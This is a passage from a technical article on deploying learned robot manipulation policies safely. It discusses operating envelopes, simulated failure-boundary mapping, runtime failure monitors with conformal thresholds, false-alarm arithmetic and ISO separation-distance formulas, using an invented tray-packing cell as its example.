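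The objection is also weaker in a closed cell than on a public road, because fewer unlisted things can vary when the cell has fixed lamps, one camera bracket and 12 kinds of part. A protective stop that does not use the policy's camera also still works when an unforeseen pattern causes the network to make an error.

### Mapping a boundary step by step

Once engineers have chosen the variables, they need to find out where the robot starts to fail. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, describes a way to do this in simulation. The main experiments used a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper and a scripted controller, meaning conventional software with no learned policy. A trial succeeded if the object came to rest within 3 centimetres of its target. The method has five steps:

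1. Choose the parameters. Kim used eight: friction, the object's mass, size and shape, the offset of its centre of mass, its placement, the number of obstacles, and the error in the arm's joint positions.
2. Sample widely. Kim ran 20,000 trials, half on the Franka and half on a UR5e arm with a suction gripper. Latin hypercube sampling divides each continuous range into as many slices as there are trials and uses every slice once, which leaves no part of the range untested.
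3. Concentrate tests where results change. Kim divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins, identified those with success rates between 30% and 70%, and ran another 10,000 Franka trials in that region.
4. Fit a risk model. Kim used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the parameters into a probability of failure.
5. Draw the limit. The engineers choose a success rate and solve the model for the conditions that produce it.

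The 30,000 trials took less than 14 hours on one workstation. The risk model's AUC was 0.780, meaning that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed trial than to a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and a model based on the first-stage trials alone scored 75.4%. The extra trials helped a little, but the model is better suited to comparing conditions than to predicting whether a particular pick will succeed.

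A site that needs 98% success should also change the third step, running the additional tests in conditions where the first stage found success rates above about 90%. Its operating limit will lie where the robot rarely fails, so trials in conditions with success rates around 50% are mostly wasted.

Thousands of trials are rarely practical on a real arm, so *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the results so far to guide the next trial. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, estimates the outcome for each combination of factors and the uncertainty of that estimate. It can also predict failures at combinations that have never been tested.

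### Why the 50% line is not an operating limit

Kim fitted a separate equation for friction *μ* and mass *m* in kilograms, where *P* is the probability of success:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = −1.469 + 3.691*μ* − 0.419*m* − 1.400*μm*.

The left side is zero when *P* is 0.5. Solving for friction gives Kim's failure boundary,

*μ*₅₀ = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*).

At 0.5 kilograms, the boundary is a friction coefficient of about 0.56. A robot operating at that boundary would fail half the time, or 300 times in a shift of 600 picks, so no deployer could use it as a limit.

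For 95% success, the left side has to equal ln(0.95/0.05), which is 2.944. The line becomes

*μ*₉₅ = (4.413 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*).

The table compares the two lines. The last column gives the predicted success rate at a friction of 1.2, the highest that Kim tested.

| Mass | Friction for 50% success | Friction for 95% success | Success at friction 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 kg | 0.41 | 1.22 | 94.6% |
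| 0.5 kg | 0.56 | 1.55 | 87.1% |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 | 2.11 | 70.3% |

Even for the lightest object tested, the 95% line lies above 1.2, the highest friction tested. The study therefore provides no 95% limit based on friction and mass alone, and a factory should not use the extrapolated values above 1.2 to choose a gripper pad. The predictions also average over the other six parameters, including large joint errors and up to five obstacles. A cell with an accurate arm and a clear bench would probably do better, but its engineers would have to hold those conditions fixed, run new trials and refit the equation to find out.

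Kim nevertheless recommends operating the Franka with friction above 0.49 and objects lighter than 0.94 kilograms. At both limits, the equation predicts 33% success. Kim's additional limit on joint error would raise this somewhat, but the study's own acceptance test requires 92%. The recommendation shows the danger of setting limits one variable at a time. The printed example for a 1-kilogram object also contains an error, giving a boundary of 0.62 where the formula gives 0.82.

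The success rate also does not show how the type of failure changed with friction. The robot most often ran out of time at low friction, but collisions were the most common failure above about 0.77. A grippier pad could therefore reduce the number of failures while making a larger share of them dangerous.

Kim is the sole author and works at AgentAI, the company behind ROBOGATE, so independent replication would be valuable. The boundary comes entirely from simulation, though Kim plans to check it with 500 real trials. The scripted controller is a more serious limitation for anyone deploying a learned policy. The map has no parameter for lighting, camera angle or wording, which can greatly affect a VLA's performance. To use the method with a VLA, engineers would have to add those parameters and run the VLA itself in every trial.

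### Seven policies that never succeeded

Kim tested seven VLAs separately in 68 simulated industrial scenarios. None succeeded even once, while the scripted controller completed all 68. One of the seven, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that Kim had fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite, scored 97.65% with the same weights on LIBERO, which uses a different simulator. Kim concludes that academic benchmark results do not predict readiness for industrial use.

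The policies also failed in all 20 ordinary scenarios, which suggests that they may not have been connected to the simulator correctly. The fine-tuned GR00T takes images from a front camera and a wrist camera, but Kim describes only one screen-capture camera. The software also multiplied each policy's position commands by 0.02 metres. If a policy was trained with a different scale, the arm will miss even when the policy has recognised the object correctly. Kim suspects such a mismatch in SmolVLA, which collided in 66 scenarios.

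Kim rules out a faulty set-up because the scripted controller worked, but that script calculates its own targets. It therefore does not test whether a VLA receives suitable images or whether the software converts the VLA's outputs correctly. Kim also lists differences in camera and environment between the two simulators, despite writing elsewhere that these stayed fixed. The result may reflect a mismatch between the policies and the simulator's interface as much as weakness in the policies.

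*MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, avoids this uncertainty by testing each checkpoint through the interface used in its fine-tuning. Before measuring any operating limits, an integrator can make a similar check by replaying a recorded demonstration through the new set-up to see whether the arm repeats it, then running the policy in a copy of a training scene. If either test fails, any limits measured for friction or lighting would be meaningless.

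Kim's results also show why an envelope needs separate limits for success, collisions and time. The fine-tuned GR00T's gripper missed the object every time, but the model still got 49 out of 100 on Kim's overall confidence score because it was fast and never collided with anything.

### One limit for several tasks

A single limit that is right on average can still be wrong for individual tasks. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA tested the driving VLA Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded clips. They added noise or fog to the images or changed their brightness, then compared the planned path with the recorded one. They set the noise limit at the highest tested level where the average path error was less than 15% higher than with clean images.

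The limit was a noise level of 50 over all clips, and also for lane-keeping and following another vehicle. For passing, right turns, stop signals and intersections it was 70, the highest level tested. For nudging to the right around an obstacle it was only 30, although this category had just seven clips. The researchers suggest that traffic lights remain visible in a noisy image because of their strong contrast, whereas a nudge requires the planner to locate the lane edge to within centimetres. A manoeuvre that looks simple to a person may therefore need a stricter limit.

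The evidence suggests these differences but does not firmly establish them. The limit for stop signals fell below 70 in 44% of resamples of the clips, and the 95% interval for the lane-keeping limit runs from 10 to 70. On the clips with a labelled manoeuvre, the overall limit was 50 instead of 70 because the average error at 70 exceeded the allowance by only 5 millimetres.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also measured how severe the failures were. Alpamayo R1 produces a written explanation with each path. When a disturbance changed the explanation, the path shifted by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it didn't. They sorted the cases with changed explanations into six bands by the size of the shift. The two most severe bands contained 11.8% of these cases at stop signals and 2.9% in lane-keeping. As shares of all disturbed clips, including those with unchanged explanations,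 these figures are about 2.9% and 0.8%.

The noise limit was therefore looser for stop signals than for lane-keeping, but the failures were more severe. A large shift in the path does not necessarily mean a crash, and the study covers only one model. Its proposal to record both a threshold and a severity for each situation is still useful in a factory. In the tray-packing cell, a heavy part that the arm occasionally throws onto the walkway needs a stricter limit than a light part that it often fails to pick up.

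### Safety margins

The allowed range should be narrower than the range that passed in tests, because sensors have errors and conditions drift between checks. Suppose the tray-packing policy meets its target with the camera turned by up to 3 degrees. The check at the start of each shift measures the angle to within 0.5 degrees, and the bracket can move by up to 1 degree during the shift. The largest acceptable reading is then 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 degrees.

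The 3-degree limit also needs enough trials at that angle to support it. For a target success rate of 97%, 157 picks with no more than one failure would be enough.

Several changes at once can do more damage than their separate effects suggest, so the limits need to be tested in combination. Eight variables, each with a lower and an upper limit, have 2⁸, or 256, combinations of extremes. At 157 picks each, testing them all would take about 40,000 picks, or 67 shifts. Five variables have only 32 combinations, which would take just over eight shifts. Holding a variable constant can therefore be cheaper than testing its whole range.

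### What to do at a weak spot

Suppose tests show that the arm often drops shiny parts in low sun. The simplest response is to exclude that combination by setting the software to reject shiny parts while the sun is on the tote. This takes effect immediately and needs no new policy, but people then have to pack those parts by hand.

The factory can also remove the problem, in this case with a blind. *AutoEval* (2025) describes equally simple measures for keeping learned policies running on real arms. A drawer and a cloth were taped to the table, and a toy sink was covered with plastic film so that the gripper would not jam in it. Software kept the arm within fixed position limits and capped the effort of each joint. Measures like these work for any policy, including later versions of the current one.

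Retraining is worthwhile if the robot has to work in the full range of conditions, for example because it is used outdoors. But retraining can improve performance in some conditions and worsen it in others. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* found that after a policy was retrained with new demonstrations, results at most combinations of factors stayed the same or improved, while a few got worse. The factory would therefore have to repeat tests across the envelope, including in conditions where the old policy worked well.

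Finally, a person can supervise the arm during the difficult hour. Supervision suits slow, harmless failures, such as a part that ends up crooked in the tray. Nobody can react quickly enough to stop an elbow swinging over the walkway, and constant supervision uses up much of the labour the robot was meant to save. For the shiny parts, the blind is the best first choice, with exclusion until someone has fitted it.

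### An envelope for the tray-packing cell

The following limits are invented, like the cell itself. The tests go beyond the allowed ranges where a margin is needed.

| Variable | Allowed range | Observation at run time | Evidence | Response outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 12 listed part numbers, up to 0.8 kg | Barcode on each tote | Picks of all 12 parts over several days | Reject the tote |
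| Lighting | 300 to 900 lux, blind closed | Light sensor at the tote, switch on the blind | Picks at 250 and 1,000 lux | Park the arm and call an operator |
| Camera pose | Within 1.5 degrees of the reference | Image of a printed marker at the start of each shift | Picks at up to 3 degrees | Realign the camera before starting |
| Layout | Tote and tray against their stops | Switch at each stop | Picks with both moved by 10 mm | Keep the arm parked |
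| People | Nobody within the arm's reach | Safety scanner, independent of the policy | Measured stopping distances | Protective stop |
| Speed | Full speed if the walkway is empty, otherwise half | Safety scanner and speed monitor | Picks and stopping distances at both speeds | Protective stop |
| Instruction | One fixed sentence | Text comparison in the cell software | The same sentence in every test | Block the instruction |
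| Network | Next action chunk arrives within 150 ms | Time stamp on each chunk | Picks with delays of up to 200 ms | Hold position, then park |
| Software | Tested policy, controller and settings | Comparison with the approved version at start-up | All the tests above | Do not start |

The speed entry requires picks at both speeds because a slower arm changes the sequence of images the policy receives. Half speed gives a person more time to move away, but it could also lower the success rate, so that people have to go to the tote more often to clear failed picks.

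The table has no entry for the oily film on the machined parts, because the cell has no sensor for it. The factory can require its supplier to degrease the parts, but an oily batch would still pass every check in the table. The first sign of trouble would be the arm's behaviour, such as repeated attempts to grasp the same part.

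## Detecting that a learned policy is failing

A runtime monitor is software that checks a running policy for signs of trouble, such as the repeated grasps that oily parts might cause, and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. In laboratory tests, the best monitors detect most failures but also interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. Where most picks succeed, these false alarms can easily outnumber the correct ones.

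### What a monitor can watch

A monitor computes a score from its observations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Current monitors use six kinds of signal.

| Signal | What the score measures | Example in the tray-packing cell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope variables | Sensor reading against its limit | Too little light at the tote | Misses anything without a sensor |
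| Unfamiliar input | Difference from images in successful rollouts | A part with a new coating | The change may be harmless |
| Disagreement among actions | Spread of sampled action chunks, or change from one chunk to the next | The arm wavers between two parts | Misses confident mistakes |
| Internal features | Resemblance of the policy's intermediate values to those in earlier failures or successes | A pattern that accompanied missed grasps | May not carry over to new tasks |
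| Task progress | Verdict of a second model that watches the video | The arm hovers over the tote | Slow |
| Predicted outcome | Forecast of how the scene will change | A part about to slip off the tray | Depends on the quality of the forecast |

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, from human reviewers to runtime monitors, and finds that verdicts become less credible as they require fewer resources and come earlier and more often. Signals from inside the policy are the easiest to obtain, but they describe the policy itself and relate only indirectly to success at the task. An operator who inspects the finished tray gives a more credible verdict, but this takes labour and happens after the pick is over. The finding is a qualitative pattern across the literature, so a factory would need tests of individual monitors to learn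 how much credibility it gives up for a faster alarm.

### Setting the threshold from 50 successful picks

Most recent monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a sample of successful rollouts. Engineers run the policy until they have *M* successes, record the score throughout each one, and note its peak. They then sort the peaks from lowest to highest and use the one in position

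*k* = ⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

as the threshold, where *δ* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the rule in Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. With 50 successful picks and a 5% target, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest peak.

If a new successful pick happens under the same conditions as the 50 recorded ones, its peak is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 positions below, between or above the recorded peaks. The rule raises an alarm only for the top two positions, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%.

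Some monitors omit the "+ 1". For example, *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected quantile and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With 50 successes, the threshold would be the 48th peak and the false-alarm rate would be 3/51, or 5.9%.

The rule also needs at least 19 successes to guarantee a 5% target. With ten, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%, even using the highest peak.

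The threshold can also vary during the rollout. *Foresight* (2026), which computes its score from a network that predicts how the scene will respond to the robot's actions, uses

*δ*_t = *μ*_t + *q**σ*_t.

Here *μ*_t is the average score of successful rollouts at time *t*, *σ*_t reflects the usual spread of those scores, and *q* comes from the calibration rollouts. Because the threshold changes over time, a score that is normal during a grasp can trigger an alarm while the arm carries the part. But Römer and colleagues point out that this method relies on every success following a similar schedule. If the arm grasps a part on its second try, every later step happens late, and the harmless delay may look like a failure.

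### What the threshold guarantees

The guarantee covers new *successful* rollouts drawn from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. The chance that the monitor raises an alarm at any point during such a rollout is at most *δ*.

Even this guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of 50 picks that the engineers might have collected. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from a stricter guarantee that holds, with a stated probability, for the particular calibration set collected. The difference matters with small samples. If the threshold is the second-highest of 50 peaks, there is a 28% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5%, and a 3% chance that it exceeds 10%. A factory that wants 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5% can collect 59 successful picks and set the threshold at the highest peak.

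The guarantee does not cover missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the 5% target but catch only about 4% of failures. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would require failed rollouts as well as successful ones. The tray-packing cell will produce failed rollouts, since 18 picks fail in an average shift. If the monitor catches 29 failures in a row, and the failures are independent, the factory can be 95% confident that the monitor detects at least 90% of failures of that kind.

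The false-alarm guarantee also no longer strictly holds when the site changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which describes a monitor for two-armed robots, lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. As with SureSim's paired trials, picks from one morning are not a fair sample of the whole day.

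### Sentinel: erratic motion and lack of progress

Agia and colleagues introduced Sentinel in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). Sentinel runs two detectors side by side because a policy can fail by behaving erratically or by steadily doing the wrong thing.

The first detector, STAC, uses the overlap between action chunks. If a policy predicts 16 steps and the robot carries out eight, the last eight steps of the old chunk cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. STAC samples many chunks at each replanning step and measures how far the two sets of predictions for that period differ. It adds up the differences over the rollout:

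*η* = Σ_i *D*(old predictions at step *i*, new predictions at step *i*),

where *D* is a statistical distance between the two sets. Comparing whole sets matters because a policy may have several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and two single samples could differ for that reason alone. An alarm follows when *η* exceeds the threshold.

The second detector is a vision-language model. It receives a task description, a video of the rollout so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing.

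In a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, the policy succeeded 91% of the time with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of other sizes. STAC caught 99% of the failures with the other sizes and raised false alarms in 7% of the successes. Three monitors that compared the images with those of successful rollouts raised an alarm in every success with the other sizes, so a monitor based only on unfamiliarity would have stopped the robots even when they could handle the new box.

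STAC did much worse when the policy failed while acting consistently. In simulated tests designed to produce such failures, it caught only 44% of them. Sentinel, which adds the vision-language model to STAC, caught 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms.

On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, the results were as follows.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
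|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

These counts are encouraging but small. Detecting ten of ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%, and one false alarm in ten successes is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The detection times run from the start of the rollout, and Agia describes Sentinel as detecting failures as they occur, so these times do not show that it gave advance warning.

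### FIPER: unfamiliar images and scattered actions

FIPER, a monitor developed by Römer and colleagues, is designed to warn earlier. It raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also scattered.

Two small networks measure how unfamiliar an input is. Both receive the policy's internal summary of the camera image. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on successful rollouts. The unfamiliarity score is the difference between their outputs, which is small on familiar inputs and tends to be larger on new ones.

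To measure scatter, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, sorts the predicted gripper positions for each future step into the cells of a grid, and computes the entropy

*E* = −Σ_c *p*_c log₂ *p*_c,

where *p*_c is the share of samples in cell *c*. Suppose the policy produces 32 samples. If half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, in two tight groups, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 land in different cells, it is 5 bits. Variance would not separate these cases as well, because two tight groups far apart also have a high variance.

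FIPER sums both scores over a sliding window so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, mostly with altered objects or starting positions.

| Task | Test rollouts | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
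| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Average | | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The false-alarm rate is far above the targets of 1 to 10% over which Römer and colleagues averaged. One reason is that these results use a more sensitive threshold, set separately for each moment, which carries no guarantee for the whole rollout. With thresholds that have this guarantee, false alarms fell to 13 to 16%, still above the targets, which Römer and colleagues attribute to the altered test conditions. However, FIPER then caught only 59 to 72% of failures, and its alarms came almost halfway through the time limit.

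FIPER scores 0.65 on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy and speed. A monitor that never raises an alarm would score 0.5, as would one that raises an alarm at the start of every rollout, so there is plenty of room for improvement. The scores for FIPER and the monitors it was compared with may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks.

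Römer and colleagues also tested STAC, which caught only 9% of failures in sorting, 35% in stacking and 49% in pushing the T. They attribute this to the many valid ways of doing these tasks, because successive predictions can differ sharply when the policy commits to one of them. They had also replaced STAC's running total with a sliding window. The running total was more accurate, mainly because failed rollouts last longer, but its alarms came much later. A deployer should therefore compare any monitor with a simple timer, which needs almost no resources and would catch many of the same failures.

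### SAFE: reading the policy's internal features

FIPER and STAC learn what is normal for one task. *SAFE* (2025) aims for a single detector that works on many, including tasks it has never encountered. It takes the values in the last layer of a VLA, just before the network turns them into actions, and passes them to a much smaller network. Researchers train this network on successful and failed rollouts, labelled only by their final result. In one version the score is

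*s*_t = Σ_i *σ*(*g*(*e*_i)),

where *e*_i is the set of internal values at step *i*, *g* is the small network, and *σ* squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The sum runs from the start of the rollout to the present. This takes less than a millisecond per step, whereas drawing ten action samples made the VLA π0 about 1.5 times slower.

The LIBERO simulator ends a rollout when the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts are always the longest, and a detector that only measured elapsed time would appear to detect failures perfectly. The researchers removed this advantage by judging all rollouts of a task at the same elapsed time.

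The results for SAFE, a failure detector, are reported as AUC, on which random guessing scores 50%. In simulation, SAFE scored 81% on tasks used in training and 78% on new ones. The real-robot test used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, such as unfolding a cloth or putting a marker in a cup, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. SAFE scored 87% on the training tasks but only 64% on the three tasks held out each time, where the next best method scored 60%.

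If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 87% catches about 48% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With an AUC of 64%, it catches about 13% at the same false-alarm rate. SAFE was still the best of the monitors compared, but a factory could not expect a detector with that performance to catch most failures on a new task.

The false-alarm rates did not hold reliably on new tasks either. With thresholds set on known tasks, SAFE exceeded its target false-alarm rate on three of five benchmarks.

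SAFE often raised its alarm before the point where a person watching videos of the failed rollouts said they would have intervened. With one VLA on LIBERO, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step. The arm has hardly moved by then, so the detector must be responding mostly to the scene or the instruction. This could be useful for rejecting a difficult tote before the pick begins, but it doesn't show whether the detector would catch a part slipping later.

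### Monitors from 2026

Several monitors published in 2026 address these weaknesses. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far the VLA's last-layer features lie from their usual range. It starts the action calculation from the same random noise each time, so that the noise does not change the features. A second score compares successive action chunks that the policy has already produced, so it needs no extra samples. On real and simulated tasks, VLA-FAIL often outperformed monitors that need far more computation. Because it needs little computation and no failed rollouts, it is a good candidate for a cell like the tray-packing one, where the factory has many successful picks and few recorded failures.

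*SAFECAST* (2026) trains a failure detector on a VLA's internal states, specifically for conditions that change after deployment. This is the right problem to address for a factory, but the factory's engineers would still have to measure the false-alarm rate with their own lighting and parts.

Detection speed alone is a poor basis for choosing a failure detector. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can have a short detection time and still be useless if it raises alarms on very few rollouts, or immediately on all of them. A vendor who quotes an average warning time should therefore also give the detection rate and false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

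### How many alarms are right

Suppose the tray-packing monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful picks. In a shift of 600 picks, 18 fail and 582 succeed. The monitor catches about 16 of the failures and misses two. It also interrupts about 29 of the successful picks. Only 16 of the 45 alarms, or 36%, are correct.

In general, the share of correct alarms is

*dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*)),

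where *q* is the policy's failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The table shows how strongly it depends on *q* and *f*. The last two rows apply laboratory results to the cell only to illustrate the arithmetic, since both monitors would perform differently there.

| Case | Failing picks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of alarms that are right |
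|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 18 | 16 | 29 | 2 | 36% |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 18 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 74% |
| Better policy, same monitor as in the first row | 6 | 5 | 30 | 1 | 15% |
| Sentinel's rates with the real chair | 18 | 18 | 58 | 0 | 24% |
| FIPER's average rates | 18 | 16 | 204 | 2 | 7% |

In the third row, the policy has improved from 18 failures a shift to six, but each of the monitor's alarms is less likely to be correct because nearly all of them now come from good picks. The factory would have to raise the threshold after each improvement to keep the same share of correct alarms.

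For at least half the alarms to be correct in the original case, the false-alarm rate has to be 2.8% or lower. A 1% target is better, but conformal prediction then needs at least 99 successful picks, and the higher threshold usually catches fewer failures. The second row assumes detection stays at 90%, which the factory would have to test.

In an eight-hour shift, 45 alarms average about one every 11 minutes. If an operator goes to the tote for each one, the monitor more than doubles the visits that the 18 failed picks alone would cause. Operators who find nothing wrong two times out of three may also start to dismiss alarms without looking. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that FIPER may not be accurate enough for an assembly line, where false alarms are costly. They suggest that a slower, more conservative setting may be better in logistics, because a misplaced object is often harmless,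 while a person has to check every false alarm.

### Confident failures, late alarms and shared blind spots

A policy can smoothly carry out the wrong task. When the robot in the *LIBERO-Plus* test picked up the soup instead of the butter, it was repeating a motion from its training, so its images and actions may both have looked normal. To detect failures like this, the monitor needs an independent record of the goal. A vision-language model can compare the video with the instruction. In the tray-packing cell, the software could compare the part number on the tote's barcode with the part that arrives in the tray.

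Some failures also give no early sign. In the pretzel task, Römer and colleagues twisted the rope around its own axis before the robot started. The first images looked normal, and the problem appeared only after the robot had laid down one end and the rope sprang back. An oily part might similarly give nothing to detect until it starts to slide out of the gripper.

Other alarms are late because the monitor is slow. GPT-4o, the vision-language model used in most of the Sentinel tests, took 14 seconds on average to reply. If each pick has to finish within eight seconds, the reply arrives during the next pick. FIPER's average alarm time, 30% of the time limit, would be about 2.4 seconds here. That leaves time to prevent a misplaced part, but protecting people still requires a safety function.

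Monitors can also miss what the policy misses. FIPER measures how unfamiliar an image is from the policy's own summary of it. Römer and colleagues found that this works better than using raw images, because the summary leaves out details that do not affect the policy. But if the training data contained no oily parts, the summary may also leave out the oil film, and the monitor would rate an oily part as familiar. SAFE may have the same problem because it relies on internal values from the policy network. A separate vision-language model avoids this problem, but glare can still affect it if it shares the policy's camera.

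Adding a second monitor helps a factory less when both monitors miss the same failures. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Letting either monitor raise the alarm also increases false alarms. When Römer and colleagues let either of FIPER's two scores raise the alarm instead of requiring both, it caught 93 to 100% of failures but interrupted 57 to 95% of successful rollouts.

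A simple sensor that does not depend on the camera can be more useful than another network if it measures the right thing. Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper does not by itself confirm a secure grasp. A scale under the tray provides better evidence. If the arm has opened its gripper over the tray and the weight has not risen by the mass of one part, the pick has failed, even if the images looked normal.

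## When the robot should stop or hand over, and how

Engineers handle safety stops and task problems in separate layers. Safety functions protect people whatever the policy outputs. If someone steps within the arm's reach, the arm has to stop, because otherwise that person could lose a hand. Decisions to pause, retry or request help protect the task, and a learned monitor can contribute to them. For example, if the scale under the tray registers no new part, the arm can try again, wait or call an operator, and a bad choice wastes a few minutes.

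### Safety functions and the reliability they need

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, covers a long list of protective functions. These matter most for an arm near people:

- A protective stop halts the arm when a sensor or gate switch signals danger. A monitored standstill then checks that the arm, still under power, does not move.
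- Speed monitoring stops the arm if it exceeds a set limit.
- Speed and separation monitoring tracks the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the arm before it can reach them.
- Power and force limiting caps how hard the arm can press on a person, with lower limits for the face than for the hand.

The standard treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the tool and the workplace add hazards. For example, an arm with strict force limits may be safe to touch on its own but not after an integrator fits it with a blade. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can qualify as collaborative.

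Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions from performance level a to e by how often they may fail dangerously. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The required level depends on how serious an injury could be, how often people enter the danger zone and whether they could get out of the way. Engineers reach level d with components of known reliability, duplicate channels and self-tests that stop the machine when they detect a fault.

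A learned monitor seldom qualifies. Suppose a camera and a neural network replaced the safety scanner in the tray-packing cell and missed one person in 1,000, a much lower miss rate than the failure monitors described earlier. If ten people an hour come within the arm's reach, the network would miss someone every 100 hours, 10,000 times as often as level d allows.

That comparison is rough, because the hourly figure covers hardware faults, while the standards control software errors through rules on how engineers specify, write and test a program. But a neural network fits that process badly too, because it has no readable specification to check. A self-test can find a broken wire, but it can't detect that a network is failing to recognise people in new orange overalls, because the network's output still looks normal. The factory can let a learned monitor trigger extra stops, as long as people's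 safety does not depend on those stops and the monitor cannot cancel a stop.

Standards bodies are working out when AI may form part of a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI components by whether existing safety standards can cover them, can do so with additional measures, or cannot. ISO/IEC TS 22440 addresses the same subject. *Built for the Real World*, from Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker that contributes to TS 22440, proposes that developers measure how well the AI performs, including how reliably they can detect its failures, and manage the remaining risk. It also proposes that they monitor deployed systems for poor performance, unforeseen conditions and model drift.

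Agility has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to NVIDIA, Agility is building its system for detecting people on NVIDIA's AI computer and safety software, so AI is already becoming part of the safety layer of a commercial robot. The principles are sensible, but a deployer still needs measurements of how often the system fails to detect people in the clothing, postures and light of its own site.

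### How far away a person must be

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a minimum distance between the robot and the nearest person. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016 whose requirements ISO has mostly moved into ISO 10218-2. In simplified form, it is

*S* = *v*_h(*T*_r + *T*_s) + *v*_r*T*_r + *B* + *C*,

where *v*_h is the person's speed and *v*_r the robot's. *T*_r is the time the system takes to react, *T*_s the time the robot then takes to stop, and *B* its braking distance. *C* collects the allowances for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before it responds. The table works through an example.

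| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot while it reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Robot keeps moving before it brakes | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot brakes | Measured | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | Measured or specified | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance | | 1.09 m |

More than half of the total comes from the person's movement, but slowing the robot still helps because it stops sooner. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking force, the stopping time halves to 0.15 seconds and the braking distance falls to about 0.04 metres, which gives a minimum distance of 0.69 metres. If people on the factory's walkway pass 0.9 metres from the arm, at full speed the arm would have to stop for each of them, but at half speed it could keep working. The scanner would have to slow the arm before anyone reached the walkway.

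A check designed for stationary obstacles isn't enough to protect people. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calculates the stopping distance of a warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 metres per second, reacts in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clearance, which is enough for a pallet. But the robot takes one second to react and stop, and a person walking towards it covers 1.6 metres in that time, so it would need 2.55 metres.

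The separation formula does not include benchmark scores. A policy that fails half its picks needs the same 1.09 metres as one that never fails, because the calculation assumes the arm is moving straight toward the person. For the same reason, *v*_r should be the speed limit that the safety function enforces, even if the robot usually moves more slowly.

The formula also leaves out some hazards. It has no term for the load, but a steel part that slips out of the gripper at 1 metre per second, 1 metre above the floor, lands about 45 centimetres away and may then roll towards the walkway. Force limits assume blunt contact, but a force that is harmless when a padded gripper spreads it over a palm can cut skin when a sharp edge applies it. A robot can also hand a nurse the wrong medicine while moving slowly and touching nobody. Each of these hazards needs its own measure, such as a gripper that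 keeps hold of the part without power, a cover over the sharp edge, or a barcode check on the medicine.

### When stopping is worth the cost

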